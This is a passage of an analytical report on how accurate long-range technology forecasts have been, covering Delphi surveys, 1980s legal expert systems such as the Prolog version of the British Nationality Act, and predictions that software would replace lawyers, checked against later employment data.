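Some of the Japanese topics weren't due until after 2010, which makes the 10% look worse than it is. Yokoo lists 13 that experts judged more than five years ahead of schedule, including space tourism and artificial intelligence that mimics thought processes in the brain. But all 13 were only "partly realised", and it is unclear what that meant for artificial intelligence in 2009. Yokoo worked for the institute that runs the surveys, so the overall figure of about 70%, which includes partly realised topics, is less independent than the other results here.

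Kott and Perconti gave partial credit, but this made little difference because 71 of the 81 forecasts scored exactly 0 or 1. Counting only those rated more than half true gives 59 of 81, or 73%. They also dropped statements that were too vague to assess, such as the "growing role of information". This matters less than it might seem, because the American project that Fye worked on had to do the same, and vague statements are often the easiest to mark as true. Kott and Perconti probably lowered the score by removing the forecasters' caveats, which turned "possible, if research succeeds" into a flat prediction.

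None of these success rates counts developments that forecasters missed, so those misses don't explain the spread either, though leaving them out makes all the figures look better. Kott and Perconti call the omission perhaps their most profound limitation, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may be in more trouble than one that expects a weapon that never comes.

Kott and Perconti report an even higher figure of 89%, the share of forecasts that pointed to a field where researchers had made significant advances and were still working. This may be useful to the head of a laboratory, but it is a very easy test, which a forecast of commercial fusion power would have passed for decades. They also had some interest in the answer, because they ran a laboratory and concluded that long-range forecasts can help manage research spending.

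They cite another long-range study in support. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 predictions about mental health care thirty years after a panel made them. The panel had predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and it was right about 13 of the 18 (72%). Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5% of the time. This is decent evidence of some skill, but the 72% isn't comparable with the 14% from Fye and colleagues, because a guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question and usually a much smaller chance of naming roughly the right year.

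### Computing was easier to forecast than transport

Several studies with different scoring rules found that forecasts about computing and information technologies were more accurate than most others. Albright grouped Kahn and Wiener's innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than about 50%. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain the difference from their data.

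Among the military forecasts, 36 of the 38 information ones were at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With a stricter cut-off of more than half true, the probability is 3.5%.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing already had a long record of rising performance and falling cost, and the trend continued. Forecasters could extend it and ask what people would do with much cheaper machines. They had no similar trend to extend when they predicted human hibernation.

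This is compatible with the poor record of IDC and others on NetWare, Windows Phone and the chip market, because those forecasts were about a different question. The prediction of "pervasive business use of computers" would have been right whichever company made the computers and whatever software they ran. The trend that made computing predictable as a whole did not help forecasters choose between Novell and Microsoft.

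Transport forecasts have been less accurate. Transport was already one of the weaker fields in Yokoo's assessment, along with energy. In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues (2026) examined 167 transport topics from the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Accuracy was about 25% across 647 observations, according to *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, an account by HSE University, the Russian university where the study originated. Forecasts for aviation and rail were the least accurate. The researchers blame environmental constraints, institutional inertia and the long life of infrastructure, all of which can delay a technology that already works.

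They also found what they call a "forecastability pit". Forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle stages, when people were first putting them to practical use or making the first improvements. Forecasts were much more accurate both for technologies still in research and for those already spreading. One would expect accuracy to improve steadily instead, since less remains to be settled as a technology matures.

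Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that many technologies fail at this point for economic reasons, in what investors call the "valley of death". Several rival solutions may work, and the forecaster has to predict which will sell. Sukharev's example is battery and hydrogen cars. At the research stage, by contrast, the question is mainly whether engineers can make something work, and once a technology is spreading, forecasters can measure its adoption.

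This is plausible, but Sukharev offers it only as a possibility. He also switches between middle-stage technologies and medium-term forecasts, which aren't the same, since a half-developed technology can be the subject of a two-year or a twenty-year forecast. If the pit also exists outside transport, it is a problem for annual predictions, because clients most want to hear about products that have just reached their first customers.

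### What Open Philanthropy could not learn from the record

Open Philanthropy reviewed studies like these to learn how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, and concluded that it could learn little of value from them. This was partly because probabilities and baselines were missing, and partly because many forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

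Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered people aged 15 and over.

The review also suggests that forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Most long-range exercises had no plan to check the results, and they rarely compared forecasters or methods on the same questions. Japan is a partial exception because its institute scores old surveys, but a panel member asked in 1992 about 2020 faced few consequences for being wrong.

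Open Philanthropy was also unconvinced by comparisons with random guessing. The American project's 2012 extension reported that six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, but that result depends on how random guesses are modeled. The model in Mullins's follow-up assumed that each forecast named the date of an event. A prediction that fusion would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 names no date, yet many forecasts of this kind were included in the comparison with an error of zero years.

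These criticisms are fair, and they apply most to the headline percentages. They cast less doubt on the finding that computing forecasts were more accurate than others, which appeared in studies with different graders, subjects and rules. The finding that accuracy falls over longer horizons is less certain. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found that longer horizons didn't reduce the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts about its grants. However, staff wrote those questions and may have chosen easier ones for the distant future.

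### Does a second round of questions help?

Japan's surveys use the Delphi method, as the Horizon Report did, with two rounds of questions. The second round is meant to improve the forecast, but in the transport study accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round to 23.4% in the second, according to HSE University.

If each round supplied about half of the 647 observations, that drop amounts to only about ten forecasts. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two unrelated samples the size of these rounds more than a third of the time. The rounds covered the same topics, so a topic-by-topic comparison could be more convincing. For now, it is safer to conclude that the second round didn't help than that it did harm.

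Olesia Maibakh, a co-author of the study, thinks feedback can increase the pressure to conform and suppress unusual answers that might be right. She would replace the second round with a discussion of why the experts disagree.

Other evidence on the second round is mixed. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia. It found that the second round systematically shifted the experts' ratings of how important topics were, and that in most cases the answers became more spread out. But *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that in a later Japanese survey the range of expected dates narrowed for about half of the topics. In about a fifth of them the median date moved, usually to two or three years later, which was a useful correction if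 the first answers were too optimistic.

Agreement among forecasters matters particularly to people who don't think forecasts should be judged by their accuracy. Rowe and Wright (2011), whose argument Kott and Perconti summarise, suggest that the consensus people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast. A government could benefit from having some two thousand specialists consider the same research priorities, even if most of the dates they predict are wrong. But forecasting can be defended this way only if it produces a consensus, and the findings of Sokolov and his colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

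The defence is also of little use to someone who buys a list of predictions without having helped make it. Kott and Perconti disagree with Rowe and Wright, and argue that an inaccurate forecast is worse than none. That goes a bit too far, since a forecast with the wrong date can still direct attention to the right technology. But a buyer who must commit a budget by a certain year has more reason to agree with them than a research ministry does.

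## Legal expert systems: what was promised in the 1980s and what followed

A legal expert system is a program that gives legal advice by applying rules that people have written. In the 1980s, researchers and legal journalists expected these programs to spread from lawyers' offices to the public, and perhaps one day to replace some judges. Little of this had happened by 2000, and though much more has happened since, it has mostly been through a different technology.

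The rules usually have the form "if A is true, then conclude B". A separate program, the inference engine, applies them and asks the user for any missing facts. A developer can therefore, in principle, reuse the engine with rules about another subject, according to *R.I.P. Van Winkle?*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw.

### The British Nationality Act as a set of rules

The best-known example came from Imperial College London. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated most of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language built on a simple form of logic. The Act begins with citizenship by birth. Leaving out some complications, the rule is that Peter is a British citizen if:

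1. Peter was born in the United Kingdom,
2. he was born on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force, and
3. on the day he was born, at least one of his parents was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it takes each condition in turn and looks for a stored fact, a calculation or another rule that settles it. If it finds none, it prompts the user for the answer.

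In the published example, the user wants to know whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when he was born (3 May 1983), whether he was born in the United Kingdom (yes) and who his father is (William). William was born in 1952, before the Act, so a different section applies to him. The program asks whether he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies on 31 December 1982 and had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user answers yes to both, and after a few more questions the program confirms that Peter was a citizen. The user can type "why" at any point to see which rule prompted a question, and "how" at the end to see the steps.

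The question about the right of abode is a legal one, and a user who can answer it may not need much help with the rest. Other questions depend on judgement. Section 50 of the Act defines "settled" partly by whether a person is ordinarily resident in the country, so the program can replace the word with further conditions. But somebody still has to decide whether a mother who spends half of each year abroad is ordinarily resident.

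The word "newborn" causes a similar problem. The Act presumes that a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom is a citizen, and the program asks the user whether the child was newborn when found. That is easy to answer for a one-day-old baby but harder for a six-week-old. Elsewhere the Act uses undefined phrases such as "good character". Sergot and his colleagues had the program assume that these phrases applied and attach a condition to its answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The condition discloses the assumption but leaves the question people are likely to dispute unanswered.

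Prolog also handled abandoned infants wrongly, because it normally treats anything it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, it can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified and denies the child citizenship. But the Act presumes that the child is a citizen unless somebody shows otherwise. The team had to rewrite the rule so that it excluded a child only after the user had identified both parents and neither qualified.

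Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, a self-contained part with about 150 rules ran on a small computer, and the team estimated the complete Act would need about 500. The Legal 500, a guide to law firms, reports that people judged the project a success, but calls the Act a poor test case because it relies on relatively unambiguous information. The team had chosen the Act partly for that reason and partly because courts had not yet interpreted it.

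MIT Technology Review's *Logging On to Your Lawyer* (2005) notes that nobody ever put Sergot and colleagues' program into service. It wasn't a failed product, because they had never meant to build a fully functional system. The program demonstrated a capability, but the forecasts of the time were mostly about adoption.

### The Latent Damage System, FINDER and SAL

The Latent Damage System went further than most legal expert systems because it was published. Phillip Capper, a lawyer and former programmer, and Richard Susskind, who had studied legal expert systems for his doctorate at Oxford, released it in 1988. It dealt with the time limits for suing over damage that stays hidden at first, such as faulty foundations. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010), it covered six pages of dense legislation and was meant for expert users. A lawyer who faced the problem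 once every few years might well have found it helpful, but few lawyers would have needed it every week.

FINDER, by the Australian legal scholar Alan Tyree, worked from past cases instead of if-then rules. It dealt with disputes between the finder of an object and the occupier of the land where it was found. Tyree explains in *FINDER* that the program asked ten yes-or-no questions and compared the answers with eight decided cases. It predicted that the user's case would end the same way as the most similar one. It then wrote a short legal opinion that cited that case as authority and explained why the most similar case with the opposite result was different.

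Some matching facts count for more than others. In a later version of Tyree's method, which AustLII, a free legal information service, describes in AustLII's *Case-based (example-based) inferencing using DataLex*, the weight of a match is the inverse of the fact's variance. For a yes-or-no fact that is true in a share p of the cases, the variance is p(1 − p). With eight cases:

- if the fact is true in four cases, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weight is 4
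- if it is true in only one, the variance is 0.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.109, and the weight is about 9.1

A match on the rarer fact therefore counts more than twice as much.

FINDER made a second prediction by a quicker method. If the two disagreed, it flagged the case as difficult and advised the user to have a human lawyer look at it. Tyree conceded that eight cases made a very small knowledge base and that the program might become "only more confused" as it grew. FINDER also left some legal questions to its user, such as whether someone counted as the "occupier" of the premises.

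SAL, the System for Asbestos Litigation, calculated the dollar value of asbestos exposure claims by applying rules taken from lawyers and insurance adjusters to the facts of each claim. This was a promising use for an expert system because the claims were numerous and similar, and insurers had good reason to want consistent values.

### The forecasts of 1986 and 1987, scored

In March 1986, Tyree published "Will Justice Fall to Bits?" in the Australian magazine *Current Affairs Bulletin*. He expected legal expert systems to go through five phases, which Slaw lists from a summary that its columnist wrote at the time:

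1. Lawyers would use them in areas where they were not fully up to date.
2. Paralegals would use them in matters too small to justify a lawyer's fee.
3. Members of the public would use them, perhaps to decide whether to see a lawyer.
4. Members of the public would use them instead of a lawyer.
5. The systems would resolve disputes, as an "electronic judge".

Tyree justified the last phase by cost, arguing that many people might have to choose between machine justice and no justice. He also warned that lay users would probably accept the advice uncritically.

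In January 1987, the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, published Nancy Blodgett's "Artificial intelligence comes of age". She suggested that consulting an expert system might one day become part of the professional standard of care, the level of skill a lawyer must show to avoid liability for negligence. A lawyer who settled an asbestos claim for less than SAL's figure could conceivably face a malpractice suit. Blodgett also thought firms could charge clients less and still make more profit. She acknowledged that the systems could not hold all of a lawyer's expertise and would not suit every area of law.

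Neither forecast came with a date, at least in these summaries, so nobody can calculate slippage. The year 2000 gives them 13 or 14 years, which is generous by the standards of annual predictions. These are the results under a lenient rule that counts any software doing the job:

| Forecast | By about 2000 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawyers outside their own field | Slightly: a few systems on sale | Yes, mainly through language models |
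| 2. Paralegals on small matters | Little sign of it | Partly |
| 3. The public, before seeing a lawyer | Little sign of it | Yes |
| 4. The public, instead of a lawyer | Partly, for tax returns | Partly, for a wider range of problems |
| 5. An electronic judge | No | Not in ordinary court cases |
| Part of the standard of care | No | Not as a general duty |

The first phase had only just begun by 2000. Greenleaf (2017), in *Technology and the Professions*, recalls selling expert systems on copyright and privacy law "on stacks of floppy discs". Prism Legal's *Automating Legal Advice* includes a first-hand account of helping to build others that went into use around the turn of the century. These accounts show some use, but they come from people who made or sold the systems, and neither gives a number of users. In 2005 MIT Technology Review still described law as an industry that resisted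 artificial intelligence.

Its main example for the second phase was GetAid, an Australian program that assessed applications for legal aid and was only then about to launch commercially. GetAid could approve an application but not reject one, so a human officer looked at every case it didn't approve. This was a sensible way to save staff time without letting a program turn people away. Twenty years later, legal aid was still a field for experiments. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a two-quarter Stanford class on building and testing AI tools for legal aid.

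The phases didn't happen in the order Tyree expected. Ordinary taxpayers were using tax software in large numbers in the 1990s, when systems for lawyers were still rare. The Legal 500 describes TurboTax, which millions of Americans use each year, as a form of automated legal analysis because it applies the tax code to a person's circumstances. The Legal 500 attributes the program's success to its focus on a single, well-defined problem. By 2017, Greenleaf could add simple contracts and wills to the list of commercial uses of expert systems.

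The electronic judge has made the least progress. By 2005, judges in Australia were using a sentencing program, but only to see what other judges had done, and they still had to decide the sentence themselves. More recently, Brazil's VICTOR project has filtered appeals to the Supreme Court by whether they meet the constitutional threshold, which affects which appeals are heard but not how they are decided, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*. Greenleaf mentions online systems that resolve very large numbers of disputes, so a grader who ignores the word "judge" could give Tyree partial credit.

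The forecast about the standard of care is almost impossible to refute, because Blodgett wrote only that it *may* happen "one day". It hadn't happened by 2000, when so few lawyers used expert systems that going without one could not be called negligent. The closest development since may be predictive coding, in which software picks out the documents that a party must disclose in a lawsuit. An English court approved its use in 2016, which is far short of requiring lawyers to use it.

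A stricter grader would count only hand-written rules and give most of the 2026 results lower marks. The lenient rule seems fairer to Tyree, because the summary of his article defines an expert system by its purpose of making an expert's knowledge available when the expert is not. But it also means that he was right about what people would want and largely wrong about the technology that would provide it. Anyone who bought a system in 1987 because of these forecasts would have done better to assume that nothing would change for at least ten years.

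### Leith's explanation of the failure

Philip Leith, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, began a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and soon became one of their few early critics. His main objection is that the people who built these systems mistook rules for the whole of law. Many British law teachers of the time followed the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Leith thinks they took from him a simple picture of law as a body of largely settled rules, which suited programmers well.

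Leith and his colleague John Morison interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the law itself, worried about whether their clients were lying, and thought most cases depended heavily on which judge heard them. When barristers did argue about the law, it was because the two sides interpreted it differently. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine both sides waving printouts at the judge, each with an expert system's conclusion that its side should win.

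This objection is strong against a program that would argue cases in court, but much weaker against the nationality program. Most people who want to know whether they are citizens are not in court, and the rules settle the question for many of them.

Leith also argues that nobody had established a need for the systems. His best legal example is CASE, which was supposed to help magistrates with sentencing by organising the rules. It never got beyond demonstrations. Leith doubts that magistrates wanted a computer to tell them what to do, and cites research suggesting that technical law was not the difficult part of their work. MYCIN, a medical expert system that recommended antibiotics, performed well in the laboratory but went unused on hospital wards, partly because doctors preferred to decide for themselves how to work.

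Public money made such criticism harder to voice. The Alvey Programme, Britain's main computing research programme of the 1980s, spent £200 million of public funds and attracted almost as much from industry. It strongly favoured expert systems and logic programming. Leith recalls that in this "gold rush" people saw criticism as "letting the side down", and that the journal that published his attack on logic programming distanced itself from it. He believes the money also drew researchers away from more useful work, such as legal search engines. Merigoux (2023) similarly argues in a position paper that overreaching goals in AI and law have delayed the adoption of technology where people need it.

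The £200 million paid for the whole Alvey programme, and Leith doesn't say how much of it went to law. The nationality program was cheap because one student wrote most of the rules in two months. Alvey funding also can't be the reason legal expert systems disappointed people in Australia and the United States, where the British government wasn't paying for them.

Leith's last point is that he and others had trouble confirming the many reports of successful expert systems. The developers of DENDRAL, a program for chemists, wrote that users did not always tell them about the problems they had solved with it, and took this as "one sign of a successful application". A book review credited PROSPECTOR, a program for finding minerals, with a "hundred million dollar success story", and the program's developers wrote in to say that this had no factual basis. A 1988 study found very few expert systems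 in operation anywhere, although industry newsletters had reported otherwise.

Legal researchers had drawn much of their confidence from these non-legal examples. In law, the computer scientist Bench-Capon noted that simple commercial systems were "claimed to be successful in use", wording that leaves open whether the claims were true.

Leith calls his article a personal view, and he had been arguing the same case for 25 years. His conclusion that there was no success at all goes too far, given the systems that Greenleaf and others sold. He was also judging rule-based programs in 2010, so his article is poor evidence about legal AI today. He listed natural language processing, which is now central to AI, among the Alvey subjects that had failed to become core ideas in computing.

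### The cost of writing rules and keeping them up to date

The most important reason for the failure may be that someone had to get the rules from experts, whose time is expensive. Susskind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, based on his January 1990 report to the Council of Europe, noted that few experts would give up long periods that they could otherwise bill to clients. Few people also knew enough about both law and computing to interview them. Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, says in Legal IT Insider's *AI* that the technology or the business had often changed by the time the work was finished.

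Programs that start from a statute avoid much of this work because Parliament has already written the rules down, which is how Sadri could work so fast. But a statute's rules depend on one another, and Sergot and colleagues found that once they had hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a small change was easy to make.

Laws also change after the program is finished. Legalese's *Multitemporals* includes a modern rewrite of the citizenship rule that covers people born in a "qualifying territory" as well as those born in the United Kingdom, so the 1983 version would now give some people the wrong answer. According to Legal IT Insider, Schafer recalls that when Parliament changed the law, the academics who had built a system had often left for other projects, and its users couldn't write in the programming language.

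These costs are nearly the same whether a system has a hundred users or a million. If writing the rules and maintaining them for five years costs £200,000, each user must pay £2,000 to cover it when there are 100 users, but only 20 pence when there are a million. This would explain why tax software succeeded and systems for specialist lawyers mostly didn't. Greenleaf gives a similar explanation, that the successful systems have large markets and don't need frequent updates. Tax rules change almost every year, so the second condition doesn't fit tax software very well. Market size probably matters more, because sales in a large market can pay for the updates.

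### Susskind's defence

Susskind was one of the field's leading enthusiasts, but in the *Modern Law Review* in March 1986, the same month as Tyree's forecast, he listed five obstacles, which Slaw summarises. No satisfactory commercial system handled both statutes and case law. Developers had no guidelines to save them from solving the same problems again, and they had paid little attention to legal philosophy. Users couldn't put questions in ordinary language, and the systems didn't connect to existing legal databases.

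By 1990 he had added others, including the shortage of experts' time and uncertainty over who would be liable for bad advice. He also complained that expert systems were too often "solutions looking for problems", which is close to Leith's point about demand. He recommended them as assistants for lawyers, not as replacements. Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung (2018) reached much the same view in *Building sustainable free legal advisory systems*, after three decades of building such systems. They argue for tools that support decisions instead of "robot lawyers".

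Yet Susskind ended his 1990 paper by forecasting that AI would begin to deliver substantial business benefits during the decade, and he thought law was especially promising. In the same paper, he called early commercial results "very encouraging" but reported that returns on investment were low. The forecast did badly in law. Leith writes that by 2000 most researchers had stopped using the term "legal expert system" and were promising "decision support" instead.

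Susskind later argued that the original aim of expert systems had survived. He writes that he had always defined them by what they did, which was to make scarce legal knowledge more widely available. By that definition, online advice and document-drafting services provide the help that he and others "envisaged back in the 1980s", whatever software they run on. He and his son Daniel have also argued that the invention of the web drew researchers away from expert systems.

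Greenleaf agrees that the web drew people away from expert systems, since he was one of them, but he doesn't accept that checklists and FAQs do most of what these systems were for. Expert systems were meant to apply complicated legislation to one person's situation, and a web page of general guidance leaves that step to the reader.

Leith refuses to count websites that ask the user a series of yes-or-no questions as expert systems, because he considers them mere decision trees. This is too strict. Sergot and his colleagues had pointed out that each complete branch of a decision tree corresponds to a single rule, so a question-and-answer site can do the same job as a small expert system. Leith's definition excludes nearly everything that worked, whereas Susskind's is so broad that almost any useful legal website counts as a success.

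Document drafting is the stronger part of Susskind's defence, because the software does apply a lawyer's knowledge to one person's answers and produces something that person can use. But in 1990 he had already named it as the one exception to the low returns, at least in the United States, so a forecaster who simply expected that trend to continue would also have predicted its success.

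## Forecasts that technology would replace lawyers, 1996 to 2026

As interest in rule-based legal systems faded, Richard Susskind turned his hopes to the internet and made a bolder forecast. In *The Future of Law* (1996), he predicted that by 2015 people would get legal services mainly through "access to online legal service as opposed to consultation with human lawyers" (quoted in Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, 2018). Later forecasters expected software to replace large numbers of lawyers, law firms to face a structural collapse, and automation to eliminate 114,000 British legal jobs. So far, the United States has more lawyers than it had when any of these forecasts was made.

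Some of these claims are about lawyers' tasks, and others are about their jobs, firms or prices. If software halves the time a task takes, a firm can employ fewer people, take on twice as much of the work, charge clients less or keep the saving as profit. A forecast can therefore be right about tasks but wrong about jobs, firms and prices.

### Susskind's twenty-year view

Susskind's *Legal informatics* (2010) describes *The Future of Law* as a 20-year view that ran from 1996 to about 2016. The 30% rule extends the deadline for a prediction due in 2015 to late 2020.

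Whether he was right depends on what the grader counts. If every online search for legal guidance counts, the web may well have overtaken lawyers by 2015, because people look up a great deal of law online. Measured in money, the web was still far behind. Clients spent about $65 billion on the 100 largest US law firms in 2007, according to Susskind. In early 2014, investors valued LegalZoom, a leading seller of online wills and contracts, at $425 million.

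Simon and colleagues think LegalZoom's success means that Susskind "might not actually be all that wrong". But LegalZoom's representatives argue that most of its customers would not otherwise have gone to a lawyer. They have an obvious interest in telling lawyers this. If it is true, though, online services could become the main source of legal help without taking much work from lawyers. Susskind anticipated such customers in 1996 and called them the "latent legal market".

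He also correctly predicted that email would become the main way for lawyers and clients to communicate, a change that affected how lawyers worked but did not replace them. He recalls people suggesting that he was "dangerous" and "possibly insane" for predicting it.

In *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), Susskind argued that "the jobs of many traditional lawyers will be substantially eroded and often eliminated", while new jobs would appear for people who could standardise legal work and build it into computer systems. He thought that within about ten years technology would catch up with the flood of information it had created, but he gave no date for the job losses.

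The word "traditional" also makes the forecast hard to refute. Susskind expected the end of lawyers who could not identify some skill that machines and cheaper workers lacked, so a defender of the forecast can always say that a lawyer still in business had one. Susskind has conceded that "the uncharitable might say" he writes the same book every four years or so. He replies that the technology keeps changing, which is true but doesn't show that the earlier books had the timing right.

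### Armies of lawyers and cheaper software

On 4 March 2011 the New York Times published John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". It described predictive coding and similar software for searching documents in lawsuits. It mostly covered changes already under way, but many people read it as a forecast for the whole profession.

Markoff was right about the task of sorting documents but less right about the jobs, because expensive lawyers were already losing this work to cheaper ones. Dorf on Law's *Robots Versus Aliens* (2011) replied within weeks that outsourcing would have taken most of these jobs from American lawyers anyway. It added that there had never been a good reason to pay law firms several hundred dollars an hour for junior lawyers to do this work.

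In April 2012 a lawyer named David Lola began a fifteen-month document review for the law firm Skadden at $25 an hour. By his account, software had marked most of the documents before he saw them. He sued for overtime pay, which US law denies to people practising law. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that someone who only does "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" isn't practising law. The case shows how far the pay and status of document review had fallen, but also that Skadden still paid a person to do it after software had been through the files.

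### "Some might say a structural collapse"

In November 2014 the British consultancy Jomati published *Civilisation 2030*. According to The Lawyer Mag's *The robots are coming*, the report said the economic model of law firms was heading for a "structural revolution; some might say a structural collapse", and gave 2030 as the year when workplace robots and their AI "could reach the point of general production". It became known for a stronger prediction, that artificial intelligence would cause the structural collapse of law firms by 2030.

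Jomati's more specific claims would be easier to score. Legal Futures' *artificial intelligence will cause “structural collapse” of law firms by 2030* lists several of them:

- **Tasks:** "knowledge bots" would take over most of the work of lawyers with up to three years' experience, and each would eventually do the work of a dozen junior associates.
- **Jobs:** firms would need far fewer associates, the salaried lawyers below partner.
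- **Firms:** very large commercial firms would suffer most, because they earn so much from associates' hours.
- **Prices:** the cost of routine legal work would fall rapidly.

According to Aldridge, in *Law firms could be ‘months’ from AI ‘tipping point’*, Jomati later reported that little of this had happened yet because most legal AI tools cost too much to compete with paralegals employed in cheaper parts of Britain. Jomati expected this to change for contract review, possibly in less than a year.

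### Three estimates of British legal jobs

The best-known forecast is from Deloitte's *Developing Legal Talent Stepping Into The Future Law Firm* (2016), which estimated that 114,000 jobs, 39% of the British legal sector, had a high chance of being automated by 2036. Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte Insight* reported that Deloitte also thought technology had already contributed to the loss of more than 31,000 jobs, although the sector had gained about 80,000 overall.

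The estimate covered the whole sector, including legal secretaries. A 2013 Oxford study ranked 702 occupations by risk of automation and gave lawyers themselves only a 3.5% chance of being replaced by computers.

The date changed as others repeated the estimate. Knight Frank's *Driving change in the legal services sector* (2017) said that 114,000 jobs could be redundant by 2020, sixteen years earlier than Deloitte had predicted. Deloitte had named 2020 as a "tipping point" for law firms, which may explain the confusion. In a later brochure, Deloitte repeated the figure and still placed the losses within "the next 20 years", which made the deadline later than in its original forecast.

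Knight Frank compared Deloitte's estimate with one from the Warwick Institute for Employment Research, which expected the sector to need 25,000 extra staff between 2015 and 2020. Knight Frank suggested that the truth lay somewhere between the two, but both could be right if demand grew fast enough, because Deloitte counted jobs that machines might take over, while Warwick estimated the change in total staff.

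The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, used a third measure. It predicted that by 2038 automation would leave the sector with 67,000 fewer full-time jobs than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of 20%, according to the Law Society Gazette. These figures imply

67,000 / 0.20 = 335,000 jobs without the extra automation, and 335,000 − 67,000 = 268,000 with it.

The sector had 291,000 full-time jobs in 2016, so the forecast was for a fall of about 23,000, or 8%. The Gazette began its report by saying that automation would "replace 67,000 legal services jobs".

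Deloitte's nearer-term predictions are too vague to score. According to Legal Futures' *Law firms that fail to change “no longer sustainable” after 2020*, Deloitte wrote that the profession would be "radically different in 10 years", meaning by now, and that firms that failed to prepare were likely to be "no longer sustainable" after about 2020. The second prediction is hard to test because any firm still trading could be said to have prepared.

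### How much time could software save?

Most of these forecasters had no data on how lawyers spend their time. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, obtained some from a company that checks law firms' invoices for corporate clients. The invoices ran from 2012 to early 2015, and those for 2014 alone came to $2.31 billion. Remus and Levy sorted the hours into thirteen kinds of task. After interviewing computer scientists, developers and lawyers, they judged how much time existing or emerging technology could save on each. For firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, the calculation looks like this:

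- **Strong effect (document review):** 4.1% of hours × 0.85 ≈ 3.5%
- **Moderate effect (including drafting, legal research and legal analysis):** 39.7% × 0.19 ≈ 7.5%
- **Light effect (including legal writing, advising clients and court appearances):** 56.0% × 0.05 = 2.8%

The total is a little under 14% with these rounded shares, and Remus and Levy put it at 13%. Firms would save that share of lawyers' hours if they adopted all the technology at once. Because law firms are slow to adopt technology, Remus and Levy spread the saving over five years and estimated that demand for lawyers' hours would fall by 2.5% a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same.

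This is a large effect compared with US labour productivity growth, which had been less than 1.5% a year, but it falls far short of replacing lawyers. Even fully automating document review would have removed only about 4% of these firms' hours, partly because contract lawyers like Lola, whom the invoices leave out, were already doing much of it. People in the industry told Remus and Levy that software had replaced contract lawyers in some of the work, but that the volume of documents had grown enough to keep employment steady.

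The 19% and 5% figures are the weakest part of the estimate because they are guesses by analogy, drawn from studies of a bank's back office and of electronic medical records. The invoices also exclude solo practitioners, who make up about 40% of practising US lawyers and may do more of the routine work that online templates can replace.

The estimate is also out of date. Remus and Levy assumed that computers could do little with unstructured writing and conversation, which language models now handle routinely. If software saved half, rather than 5%, of the time spent on legal writing, that would add about 5 percentage points to the total (11.4% × 0.45).

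In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks in the United States. That figure is a share of tasks, while Remus and Levy's 13% is a share of working time saved. If AI saved 30% of the time on 44% of the work, the total saving would also be about 13%. The Goldman Sachs estimate is a forecast of what AI could do, with no date for law and no prediction of how many firms will be hiring. It looks much more plausible now than a similar claim would have in 2017.

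### What happened to lawyers

The United States had 985,921 lawyers in 1998 and 1,338,678 in 2018, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows*. The number reached 1.37 million in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025). Growth slowed from 15.2% in the ten years to 2018 to 5.6% in the ten years to 2025. State bars sometimes change what they report, so small differences may not mean much.

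The total number of lawyers also changes slowly. About 29,700 members of the law school class of 2025 took jobs as lawyers, roughly 2% of the profession, so even if hiring fell by half, the total would hardly change in the first year. The effects of automation should show up sooner in new graduates' jobs, especially as most of the forecasts were that juniors would suffer first.

Those jobs did fall last year. Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Employment for the Class of 2025*, report figures from NALP, an association of legal recruiters and careers advisers:

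| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Graduates in any job | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
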